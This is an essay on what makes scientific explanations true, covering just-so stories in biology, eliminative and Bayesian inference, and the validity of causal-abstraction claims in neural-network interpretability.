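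Woodward also rejects explanations that cite the ether itself as a cause. If someone asks how sunlight crosses empty space, the answer that the ether carries it gets no dependency right, because nothing about sunlight depends on an ether. Woodward similarly excludes "as if" answers. If the cheese is gone and it is only as if a mouse had eaten it, the mouse does not explain anything. Bokulich agrees that when an explanation is meant to find out what exists, it has to describe the entities more or less accurately. An account of a mechanism often partly has this purpose, because it names particular parts and says what each does. If changing one of those parts would not affect the phenomenon in the way the account implies, the account is wrong about that part, even if it predicts the phenomenon correctly.

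## Unverified stories and how they are kept out

An account of a mechanism can name parts that nobody has examined and still fit everything anyone knows. Under the consistency condition, this fit is enough to make it an explanation, and every rival that fits equally well is one too. New evidence can only reduce the number of explanations, so the less people know about a phenomenon, the more explanations of it they have. For example, ten possible causes of a forest fire all qualify under Halpern and Pearl's definition until the investigator rules some out.

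This is the main objection to the consistency condition, which has an odd result in the case of Semmelweis's hospital. The claim that medical students were infecting women in the second ward failed the condition only because people knew that the students didn't work there. If the hospital had lost all record and memory of this, the claim would have met the condition, and people would have gained an explanation of the deaths by forgetting a fact.

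If every candidate on a long list counts as an explanation, "explanation" just means a candidate that nobody has refuted, and we need another word for the correct account of why the women died. A defender could say that the list does no harm as long as everyone remembers that most of it is wrong, but we would still need that other word.

### Just-so stories in biology

Biologists have argued for decades about a real version of this problem. A trait is an adaptation if it evolved by natural selection because it helped ancestors survive or reproduce. Almost any trait might have helped somehow, and nobody can observe those ancestors to check. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, complained that this made traits too easy to explain. They said biologists split an organism into separate traits and propose a story about the advantage of each one.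 If a trait turns out to be far from ideal, biologists call it a compromise between competing needs, so the imperfection is treated as an adaptation too.

Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, report that Gould and Lewontin also criticized biologists for accepting a story if it was plausible and consistent with natural selection, without considering equally plausible rivals. That standard is close to the consistency condition. Gould and Lewontin's sharpest complaint was that a lack of evidence could never, even in principle, lead biologists to reject an adaptive explanation. Gould called such accounts "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how animals got their features.

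The spandrels in the paper's title are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome in St. Mark's Basilica in Venice. Any dome that rests on arches leaves such spaces, but mosaics fill these so neatly that a visitor might think the architect designed the arches to make room for the pictures. Some traits may be by-products, as these spaces are. A beating heart makes a sound because its valves snap shut. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* offers a just-so story in which heart sounds exist to warn people of overexertion and so help them save energy. Most people know nothing that rules this story out.

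The same paper describes how such stories survive contrary evidence. Some neuroscientists proposed that brain activity always stays exactly balanced between order and disorder, because this balance is best for transmitting and storing information. The balance turned out to be neither constant nor exact. A supporter can then say that the brain makes the best trade-off between the benefits of balance and those of flexibility or stability. A more mundane possibility is that brain activity merely avoids too much excitation and too much inhibition. The trade-off story is consistent with the measurements, but it would have been consistent with almost any others, so the consistency condition would rarely exclude it.

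These stories are also easy to produce. *A hundred and two just-so stories* is a study of evolutionary tales invented by members of the "manosphere", a group of online communities for men.

### What defenders of adaptationism reply

Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, accepted the attack on unsupported stories, though he thought the most absurd ones were generations old, but he defended the search for adaptive explanations. Gould and Lewontin had mocked biologists for trying another adaptive story whenever one failed, but Mayr pointed out that every science tries another hypothesis when the first one fails. Researchers studying how birds navigate investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell one after another. Asking what a structure is for has also led to discoveries. Asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover that blood circulates.

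Mayr also argued that evidence can refute most adaptive hypotheses. Fleas have bristles and spines, and the hair they live in differs from one host species to another. A 1980 study by Traub found that unrelated fleas living on the same hosts had often evolved similar bristles. The match was so close that an expert could correctly describe some features of a host from a glance at a new species of flea. By-products of growth seem unlikely to match the host's hair so well. But Mayr also wrote that if fleas on some host lacked the expected bristles, either selection had not shaped the trait or there was more than one way of adapting. The second possibility could let an adaptive hypothesis survive a failed prediction.

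A larger problem is the order in which Mayr wanted biologists to consider the possibilities. He thought they could probably never prove that chance had produced a trait, so they should turn to chance only after every adaptive hypothesis had failed. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* recommends roughly the opposite, treating evolution without selection as the default. The order would not matter if biologists always considered every possibility, but if they stop at the first story that fits, Mayr's order favors adaptive stories.

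The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* separates the view that natural selection is enough to explain most traits from the view that looking for adaptations is the most efficient way to start. Mayr defended only the second view, which gives biologists a reason to investigate an adaptive story but not to believe it. Believing it requires comparing it with rivals, and the encyclopedia reports that biologists still publish claims that a trait is optimal without naming any alternative. Some researchers question adaptive claims in their own field. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* examines whether biologists who study the body's internal clocks have shown that accurate timing helps organisms reproduce, or have assumed it because the clocks exist.

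Costello and colleagues defend evolutionary psychology, which explains human behavior by natural selection, against the common charge that its hypotheses cannot be refuted. They say that a falsifiable hypothesis must make concrete predictions that obtainable evidence could contradict, and must be false if those predictions are false. For example, someone might claim that species change because offspring inherit traits their parents acquired. If an experiment altered some animals and their offspring were normal, a supporter could answer that the animals had acquired the wrong kind of trait. The claim becomes testable once it specifies traits caused by the environment.

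They then describe three hypotheses that evidence has refuted. One was that male homosexuality evolved because gay men helped their relatives raise more children. Another concerned changes in women's preferences for partners around ovulation, and the third was that men commit rape because they lack other access to partners.

These cases show that evidence can refute hypotheses in the field, but they don't support a hypothesis that nobody has tested. The consistency condition implies that the account about gay men and their relatives explained male homosexuality until the unfavorable data arrived. Costello and colleagues don't need that result, since they defend their field by pointing to its tests. Evolutionary psychologists took their focus on adaptation partly from the biologist George Williams, who had already called it "a special and onerous concept" in a passage that *The Elephant and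 the Spandrel* quotes. The two sides disagree about how much careful research biologists have done, but neither accepts a story just because nothing refutes it.

### The feeling of understanding

People can also accept an unchecked story because it feels right. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that scientists and laypeople treat a sense of understanding as a sign of a good explanation, and may stop looking once they have it. The philosopher Charles Peirce compared a good explanation to a key turning in a lock. Trout answers that the alchemists surely felt the key turn too, although their accounts of how substances change were false.

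Trout attributes much of this feeling to two biases, one of which is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterward, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been, and after three to six months 84 percent of them showed the bias. Explanation is also retrospective, so someone who already knows the outcome can easily find a story that leads to it and feel that the outcome was predictable.

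The other bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99 percent of the time, but they were right only 73 percent of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85 to 90 percent of the time. Physicists and economists are overconfident too, even about their own subjects.

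None of these studies tested scientific explanations directly, but Trout sees no reason why answers to why-questions should be an exception. He admits that the feeling has also accompanied excellent theories, including Darwin's. He thinks it is a reliable sign only when the theory behind it is accurate, which nobody can tell from the feeling. The feeling can also mislead people who use the support condition. How probable the evidence makes an account does not depend on how anyone feels, but people who feel certain are likely to overestimate that probability.

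### How it could have happened

An account that nobody has verified can still be useful if people don't present it as more than it is. In 1957 the philosopher William Dray pointed out that some explanations, which he called *how-possibly explanations*, answer the question "How could that have happened?" In his example, a baseball announcer reports that a fielder has caught a ball high up on a fence, and listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet tall are puzzled. The explanation is that the fielder climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform. This removes the listeners' reason for thinking that he couldn't have caught the ball, but it doesn't show that he had to catch it.

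Dray's fielder really did climb the ladder, but later philosophers mostly use the term for accounts that may be false. Robert Brandon (1990) applied it to adaptations. He thought a complete explanation of an adaptation needs five kinds of information:

- evidence that selection occurred;
- the ecological reason why some variants did better than others;
- evidence that offspring inherit the trait;
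- the structure of the population, including how much its groups interbreed; and
- the trait's history, including what it evolved from.

A how-possibly explanation fills some of these gaps with guesses. As biologists replace the guesses with evidence, it moves toward a *how-actually explanation*, an account of how the trait actually evolved. Patrick Forber (2010) replied that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions. Biologists can show that selection could produce a certain kind of trait by studying an idealized population, without evidence about any particular species. To show that selection did produce the trait in a particular species, they have to test the account against its rivals.

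Carl Craver uses a similar scale for mechanisms. A how-possibly account describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, but there is little evidence that they exist. A how-plausibly account also fits what scientists know about the parts, their abilities and their arrangement. A how-actually account describes the real mechanism.

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately predict the voltage of a nerve cell as it fires. Their equation for the flow of potassium contains a fourth power, as if four particles in the cell's membrane all had to move into position before potassium could pass. They warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture, so in Craver's terms it was a how-possibly account. Biologists later found that potassium crosses the membrane through proteins with four subunits, each of which has a charged part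 that moves when the voltage changes. The picture had therefore been partly right, although in 1952 there was little reason to think so. Craver's scale combines how much evidence an account has with whether it is true, even though one can vary without the other.

How-possibly accounts can answer the objection that something is impossible. Critics doubted that anything as complex as an eye could evolve in small steps, and Darwin answered by describing simpler eyes in living animals, all useful to their owners. How-possibly accounts can also tell researchers what to look for. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, says that if a hypothesis would explain the evidence, this is a reason to investigate it but not to accept it. He compares this with a rule that predicted schizophrenia from just a few genes, which would be extremely useful. That is a reason to look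 for such a rule but no evidence that it exists, and in fact a very large number of genes each have a small influence.

### Eliminating the rivals

Woodward also describes how a possible explanation can earn acceptance. His procedure has four premises and two conclusions:

1. The phenomenon has some explanation.
2. Whatever explains it must be at least approximately true in the respects that matter.
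3. A list of competing potential explanations covers all the possibilities, and everything on it fits what people know so far.
4. Further evidence excludes everything on the list except one account.
5. So the remaining account is at least approximately true in those respects.
6. So it explains the phenomenon.

Scientists often rely on the first premise, although it can be false, since some facts may have no explanation. Cosmologists, for example, assume that something explains why the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Many call it dark energy, although they know little about what it is.

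The second premise is the truth condition, in the form that covers dependency relations and the quantities in them. The procedure does not work without it. If a false account could explain the phenomenon, eliminating the other accounts would not show that the remaining one was true. If the consistency condition replaced the truth condition, there would be no reason to go on to the fourth premise, because every account on the list already fits what people know and so would count as an explanation.

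The third premise is hard to satisfy, because someone has to think of all the possibilities. For the fourth, Woodward accepts evidence that contradicts each rival, makes it improbable, or shows that it requires an unlikely coincidence. For example, someone might say that certain genes cause both smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself does not cause the cancer. But people who smoke more and inhale more also get more lung cancer. The genes would therefore have to come in many versions, each causing a different amount of smoking and raising the risk of cancer by a matching amount.

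The better-known alternative is *inference to the best explanation*. People who reason this way ask which account would explain the phenomenon best if it were true, often because it is the simplest or unifies the most facts. If that account is good enough, they take this as a reason to believe it. Suppose researchers find that people who sleep badly are more often depressed. Woodward lists five kinds of explanation for a correlation like this one:

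- Bad sleep causes depression.
- Depression causes bad sleep.
- Something else, such as chronic pain, causes both.
- Bad sleep causes depression, and pain also contributes to both.
- Pain and unemployment each cause both, and neither bad sleep nor depression causes the other.

The first two accounts are the simplest, so a preference for simplicity gives a reason to believe one of them before anyone collects more evidence. Woodward says that no serious researcher would accept this. A researcher who wants to show that bad sleep causes depression has to find evidence against common causes such as pain. If pain and unemployment turned out to be responsible, there would be no point in adding that the simpler accounts would have been better explanations if they had been true.

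Defenders of inference to the best explanation often cite Darwin's argument that a false theory would hardly explain so many facts so well. Woodward reads it as an argument by elimination, in which traits with no function refute the rival theory that God designed each species. He reads Thomson's argument about cathode rays the same way, because Thomson wrote that he could see "no escape" from the conclusion that the rays were charged particles.

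The two methods are closer than Woodward suggests. He lets the procedure favor one account over another when both fit the evidence but only one explains some further fact. Peter Lipton could fairly call that a comparison of how well they explain. The smoking example also involves a judgment that one story is too contrived. The difference is that Woodward wants such judgments to rest on knowledge of the subject, in this case what biologists know about genes, rather than a general preference for simple stories.

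### Four rivals and a catch-all

Mayr's other example of a testable adaptive hypothesis, the beaks of Galápagos finches, can illustrate elimination by probabilities. Suppose two species of finch share an island, and one has a much larger beak. Biologists consider four explanations. Competition for food on the island may have driven the beaks apart. The ancestors of the two species may have eaten different foods before they arrived. The larger beak may be a by-product of a larger body. Or the difference may have built up by chance since the species separated. The biologists give each explanation a probability of 0.2 and keep the remaining 0.2 for a *catch-all*, the possibility that nobody has thought of the right explanation.

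They then visit islands where only one of the two species lives, and find that beaks there are about the same size whichever species it is. We would expect this if competition were the explanation, because the species compete only where they live together. On the other three accounts, the beaks should differ everywhere. Suppose this evidence has a probability of 0.9 if competition is the explanation, 0.05 on each of the other three accounts, and 0.3 under the catch-all. Each explanation's new probability is its starting probability times the probability it gives the evidence, divided by the sum of these products, which is 0.27.

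| Explanation | Starting probability | Probability of the evidence | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Ancestors' food | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Body size | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Chance | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Catch-all | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Under the consistency condition, all four named accounts still explain the beaks, because the evidence has made three of them improbable without ruling them out. Under the support condition with a minimum of 0.8, none does yet. If the biologists had left out the catch-all and started each account at 0.25, the competition account would have reached 0.86 and passed. So whether an account passes can depend on whether people allow for accounts they haven't thought of.

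The figure of 0.3 is also the hardest to defend, since nobody can say how likely the evidence is given explanations no one has thought of. Woodward says this kind of calculation is most helpful when there is no catch-all. The final probability of competition would be only 0.46 if the figure were 0.9, and 0.82 if it were 0.05.

Collecting more evidence of the same kind may not help much. Suppose that a third of the catch-all's starting probability belongs to explanations that predict the evidence as well as competition does, and the rest to explanations on which the evidence would be impossible. This gives the average of 0.3. If the biologists visit a second group of islands and get the same result, the probabilities of the three weak rivals fall almost to zero, but that of competition rises only to 0.74. Further visits with the same result could never raise it above 0.75, because some of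 the unknown explanations predict that result equally well.

To make more progress, someone has to think of one of those explanations. Perhaps the plants on the shared island produce only very large and very small seeds, while those on the other islands produce medium ones. Each species could then have specialized in one seed size without ever competing. Biologists can test this suggestion by counting the seeds. Suppose they find plenty of medium seeds on the shared island, which has a probability of 0.9 if the species competed but only 0.05 if the seed explanation is right. If the seed explanation was the only serious possibility left in the catch-all after the second visit, the probability of competition rises to about 0.97.

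### Explanations nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists are often in the position of the biologists before anyone thought of the seeds. He called this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*. He found that scientists had repeatedly eliminated every rival they could think of but missed one that the evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, suggested that every part of a parent's body sends particles to the reproductive organs, which pass them on to the offspring. According to Stanford, it did not occur to Darwin that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

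Woodward agrees that unconceived alternatives weaken the support for a hypothesis, but he thinks scientists can look for alternatives and can sometimes exclude them without thinking of each one. For example, physicists use a few measurable quantities to describe a large family of theories of gravity. A precise measurement of one of these quantities excludes every theory in the family that requires a different value, including theories that nobody has written down. Similarly, if researchers randomly choose which patients receive a treatment for bad sleep, and depression improves more in those patients, an unknown common cause of bad sleep and depression is unlikely to explain the difference.

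This answer works well for physics and medicine, but much less well for evolutionary history. Nobody can randomly assign ancestors to different environments, and the encyclopedia's article on adaptationism says that the available evidence typically cannot distinguish between rival evolutionary hypotheses. Woodward accepts that people are not entitled to believe an explanation when they have no good reason to think they have eliminated the alternatives. Inference to the best explanation doesn't help, because an alternative that nobody has thought of might also be simpler or unify more. In what he calls a mischievous aside, Woodward suggests that evolutionary psychology and parts of economics may be especially prone to this problem.

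Stanford's problem makes the support condition harder to apply. If the catch-all deserves a large share of the probability in most fields, few accounts are highly probable, and the condition implies that science contains few explanations. The truth condition, by contrast, allows that scientists may have many explanations without being able to tell which of their accounts qualify.

### Publishing what may be false

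If scientists had to eliminate every rival before publishing, other people would never hear of most rivals. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, defend a much looser standard. They imagine a scientist, Zahra, who follows the best methods of her field and arrives at a new hypothesis. She knows that the existing research, on balance, does not support it, and she does not fully believe it. She argues for it in a leading journal anyway, and later work shows that it was false. Dang and Bright think she did what a scientist should.

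Their historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 he argued in a series of articles that X-rays and gamma rays consist mainly of particles, each made of a positive and a negative part. He knew that Charles Barkla's experiments already favored the view that X-rays were pulses in the ether. In a private letter of 1910 he called his theory only the best model "at present". In 1912 an experiment refuted the theory by showing that crystals diffract X-rays as they would diffract waves.

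Dang and Bright argue that science needs publications like Bragg's and Barkla's on X-rays. Bragg used high-energy X-rays, which behaved more like particles, and Barkla used lower-energy ones, which behaved more like waves. Their conclusions conflicted, and neither was right. But because both men published, physicists eventually learned that the way X-rays are produced affects their energy. Under a rule against publishing falsehoods, both men would have been wrong to publish. A rule requiring justification would also forbid too much, because new claims about hard problems often turn out to be wrong, and that record is part of the evidence. If scientists had to believe their conclusions, Dang and Bright say, they would have to ignore this record or think themselves exceptional.

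Dang and Bright propose a standard that is stricter than the consistency condition and would keep just-so stories out of the journals. Scientists must use the proper methods of their field and read the part of the literature that it requires. Their conclusion must then be one that they would be justified in believing if they had no other evidence. A story about heart sounds that someone made up without doing this work fails the test even if nothing refutes it. The standard covers only what scientists tell other scientists. Dang and Bright hold statements to policymakers to a different standard, since an outsider who treated every journal article as established fact would be badly misled.

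Dang and Bright's argument also does not show that a false account can explain anything. Bragg was entitled to publish his theory, but X-rays are not made of paired particles, so that could not be why they behaved as they did. If "explanation" covered every conclusion that scientists could properly publish, Bragg and Barkla would both have explained X-rays, and readers could no longer tell from the word which account to rely on. Dang and Bright mention that scientists could present such a conclusion as a candidate for further investigation, but do not insist on this. Calling it a potential explanation would serve the same purpose.

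### Which condition survives

The consistency condition fails as a condition on explanation because the less we know, the more accounts satisfy it. It still helps us decide which accounts are worth testing, since an account that the evidence has ruled out does not belong on Woodward's list. The support condition keeps out unchecked stories, but it can also exclude a true account that nobody has investigated yet, or admit a false one if people have missed the right rival. It works better as a test of when we are entitled to put an account forward, with a lower standard for publishing a candidate than for telling people that it is the explanation.

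So the truth condition, at least in Woodward's version, governs what makes something an explanation. It cannot keep out unverified stories by itself, because a lucky guess also meets it. If competition made the finches' beaks differ, it explained the difference before any biologist visited another island, but nobody was entitled to say so until someone had thought of the seeds and counted them.

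## What makes a claim about a network's computation true

On Woodward's version of the truth condition, an explanation has to be right about how quantities depend on one another. Anyone with a neural network's weights can trace these dependencies for a given input by writing out every multiplication and addition that leads to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this record the "straightforward explanation". It amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input, so every network has at least one explanation that is true in every detail.

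But for GPT-2 small, this explanation would have many millions of steps, and none of them would be about names. Researchers want something shorter, such as the claim that the network finds "Mary" by dropping the name that occurs twice. They can read every weight and still disagree about what would make this claim true.

### The level of the algorithm

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which people can describe a system that processes information:

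- The *computational level* covers what the system computes and why this suits its goal.
- The *algorithmic level* covers how the system represents its input and output, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
- The *implementation level* covers how physical parts carry out those steps.

Suppose a network adds three numbers. "It outputs their sum" describes it at the computational level. "It adds the first two, then adds the third" describes it at the algorithmic level. A list of its weights and the chips that multiply them describes it at the implementation level. The account of how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" is algorithmic, like most interpretability claims.

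Such claims are harder to check than claims at the other two levels. The network's outputs show whether it adds correctly, but not whether it adds the first two numbers first. The weights show every operation, but no operation is labeled "sum of the first two numbers".

### Four marks and two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the field that makes these claims, as the search for explanations with four marks:

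- *Model-level.* The explanation is about the network itself, not the larger product, which may also pick words at random, use other software or combine several networks.
- *Ontic.* The things it cites are real. An explanation fails this if it holds that the ether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off a desk.
- *Causal-mechanistic.* It goes from cause to effect without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" does not explain a rod's expansion in this way, but "the atoms vibrate harder and move farther apart" does.
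- *Falsifiable.* Some possible result would count against it. This resembles Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement of empirical content.

("Ontic" here describes a text that cites real things, while Craver uses the word for the view that explanations are themselves facts.)

An account can have all four marks and still be false. It might cite real attention heads, describe an unbroken chain of steps and be easy to test, but be wrong about what the heads do. *Explanatory faithfulness* adds the requirement of truth. An explanation has it to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the network's own, over some range of inputs. *Behavioral faithfulness* requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network. The two rival procedures for finding "Mary" are equally faithful to the network's behavior, but at most one of them describes how the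 network produces its output, unless the network somehow combines them.

This definition is incomplete. The procedure that drops the repeated name has intermediate results such as "the repeated name is John", whereas the network's are long lists of numbers. Someone has to specify which numbers count as "the repeated name is John" before anyone can compare the two.

### Is there one ideal explanation?

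Ayonrinde and Jaburi think each network has exactly one ideal explanation for researchers to match, which they call its "ur-explanation". It describes the network's behavior over a range of inputs in terms of the structures the network learned in training.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for this by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument. Putnam argued that scientific theories predict new results so well that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Neural networks also predict new data well, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the structures inside them correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. They then apply the same argument to a researcher's account of a network. If the account accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations represent something, it would be a miracle if the account did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

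The second application shares a weakness that critics have found in Putnam's argument. When few candidates are true, success is weak evidence of truth. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 proposed accounts of networks are right, and that all the right accounts and 5 percent of the wrong ones pass the tests. Then 495 wrong accounts pass along with the 100 right ones, so an account that passes has only a 17 percent chance of being right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a version of the argument that avoids this mistake, and acknowledge that current tests may be much too weak.

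Even if both applications succeed, they don't show that the ur-explanation is unique, a claim Ayonrinde and Jaburi simply add when they sum up. The first application supports the claim that the network contains some structure that tracks the world. The second supports the claim that a successful account is close to the truth about that structure, but more than one account can be close to the truth. For example, an account that describes single attention heads and another that describes groups of heads could both predict the activations well.

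Uniqueness also fits badly with their claim that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person who wants it. They endorse a remark by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". If they reply that only the usefulness of an explanation varies, while the target stays the same, then the target needs its own scale of precision. The straightforward explanation has one, because it leaves nothing out. An explanation in terms of learned structures has to leave something out, and the no miracles argument doesn't determine what.

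### Matching an algorithm to a network

The theory of *causal abstraction* fills the gap between an algorithm's steps and a network's activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a foundation for the whole field. The idea is that an algorithm correctly describes a network if the two respond in the same way to the same changes. The test goes as follows:

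1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating it from earlier ones.
2. Map each intermediate variable to a part of the network.
3. Run the algorithm and the network on one input, the *source*. Record the variable's value and the activations of the matching part.
4. Run both on another input, the *base*, but replace the variable's value and the matching activations with the ones from the source.
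5. Compare the two outputs. The algorithm fits if they agree for every pair of inputs and every choice of variables to replace.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network calculates S = x + y, keeps z separately as w, and then adds S and w. Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input be 4, 5, 7. If we replace the value of S in the base run with its value from the source run, which is 9, the algorithm adds 9 to the base's w of 3 and outputs 12.

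Here are four possible networks, each with two neurons between the input and the output. All four add correctly. The last two columns give the output for the base input after a researcher replaces one neuron's value with its value on the source input.

| Network | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | First replaced | Second replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | x + y | z | First + second | 12 | 10 |
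| Other pair | x | y + z | First + second | 9 | 13 |
| Mixed | x + y + 3z | x + y − z | (First + second) ÷ 2 | 15 | 7 |
| Spare copy | x + y + z | x + y | First | 16 | 6 |

The separate network matches the algorithm if S corresponds to the network's first neuron. The other-pair network gives the same sums, but it cannot be using x + y, because its neurons take the values 1 and 5 both for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and for the inputs 1, 3, 2, although x + y is 3 for the first set and 4 for the second.

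In the mixed network, neither neuron holds the sum S = x + y, but a researcher can calculate it from both. If the neurons' values are n₁ and n₂, then S = (n₁ + 3n₂)/4 and w = (n₁ − n₂)/4. For the base input, n₁ is 12 and n₂ is 0, so S and w are both 3. Changing S to 9 while keeping w at 3 makes n₁ 18 and n₂ 6. The network then outputs 12, as the algorithm requires, and the same method works for every pair of inputs.

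Trained networks usually spread information over many neurons in this way. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow a *translation* before the matching. A translation rewrites the activations as an equal number of new variables without losing information. They say a network implements an algorithm if the two match under some translation from a permitted class. Researchers can search for a translation automatically with distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes.

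The match is rarely perfect in large networks, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate causal abstraction. Researchers report how often the outputs agree after a replacement. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates the problems with algorithms that fit only partly, using GPT-2 small's addition of three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares, layer by layer, algorithms that add different pairs first.

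### When the translation does the work

The spare-copy network fails the test if each variable has to match a single neuron. But it passes if a researcher translates its activations by letting S be the second neuron and w the first minus the second. Changing S from 3 to 9 while keeping w at 3 then gives the neurons the values 12 and 9, and the output is 12, the correct sum. The output is correct for every pair of inputs. Yet someone could delete the second neuron and every sum would still be right. The network passes only because, under this translation, changing S changes the first neuron as well as the second, and the first determines the output.

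More complicated translations make the problem much worse. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that if running a program only requires some mapping from a physical object's states to the program's states, then the requirement is trivial. David Chalmers and others replied that the object's parts must also cause one another to change in the way the program specifies. Causal abstraction makes this demand exact. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the demand is trivial too if people may use any translation. Under five conditions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it:

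1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as the sentences of a language do.
2. In each layer, different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In each layer, every possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third conditions suggest why the theorem holds. If the activations identify the input, a translation can compute the value of any variable from them. If some activations produce each output, the translation can turn the result of any replacement into activations that give the answer the algorithm requires. The translation itself then carries out the algorithm, whatever the network does. The theorem doesn't apply to the other-pair network because that network breaks the second condition. Sutter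 and colleagues show that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly meet the second condition before training, if one ignores rounding.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such translations in practice. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to output yes if the items matched in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. They tested an algorithm that checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With linear translations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations, agreement between the algorithm and the network fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear translations, which were themselves neural networks, agreement was nearly perfect in all three layers. It exceeded 80 percent on this yes-or-no task even for untrained networks with random weights.

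The next experiment used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and language models from the Pythia family with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded which of the two names was repeated. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights had learned to pick the right name. But non-linear translations made the algorithm fit models of every size, and they reached 100 percent agreement even for models with random weights. A model with random weights carries out no procedure for picking names, so the perfect score measured what the translation could do. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it applies only to networks that perform the task.

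### Limits on the translation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still call any match under a translation "implementation", because people can use it to control the network by changing the algorithm's variables. But they think some true claims of this kind explain little. People usually want to know what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces have the same relation (both pairs match, or neither does). If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces.

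They also stress that the translations were hard to find, and write that even multi-layered networks could not learn them. This is true of only one of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tested, the one that begins by copying the first item, for which agreement stayed near 50 percent. For the algorithm that compares the pairs and the one about names, training found translations that worked very well.

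On this reply, the truth condition excludes almost nothing. Under the theorem's conditions, "this network implements this algorithm" is true of every algorithm for the task, and only usefulness separates good explanations from bad ones. But the ability to handle new inputs can also affect whether a claim is true. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on some names and tested it on others, agreement was low. Under that translation, a claim that a certain part of the model records which name is repeated, whatever the names are, would be false, not just unhelpful.

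Requiring a translation to work on new inputs cannot solve the whole problem, however, because the theorem guarantees that some translation works for all possible inputs, though it may be extremely complicated and impossible to find from a sample. Most researchers therefore limit the kind of translation allowed, usually to linear ones, partly because later layers can easily use information that is available as a weighted sum.

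Allowing only linear translations can rule out true claims. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded which symbol it was and whose magnitude encoded its place in the sequence. Symbols in different places could therefore lie along the same line, and no linear translation separates them.

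Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear translations can also make false claims pass. Suppose one weighted sum of a model's activations separates two groups of inputs, and changing a second weighted sum changes the output. If the groups are far enough apart compared with the variation within each, a linear translation can combine the two sums into one variable. Swapping that variable between inputs then changes the output, even if the model never uses the first sum to control the second. They call the result a "parasite feature". They prove a similar theorem, with stricter conditions, for *rotations*, which are linear translations that leave all distances unchanged.

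To demonstrate this, they invented a nonsensical grammar rule under which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". The language model Pythia-1b does not follow this rule. Yet when they used a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation, swapping the subject's gender shifted the model between singular and plural verbs.

Their other example is a hypothesis that researchers might actually believe. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, perhaps using a variable for carrying a one from the units to the tens. If it has such a variable, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the missing carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers could not find this variable using rotations, but with the slightly more flexible translation they found one that seemed to work.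 When they removed that part of the activations, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model's addition hardly depended on it. Other parts of the model might have made up for the loss, so the researchers treat this as strong evidence rather than proof. They conclude that an algorithm has to pass the replacement test to be faithful to a network, but that passing is not enough.

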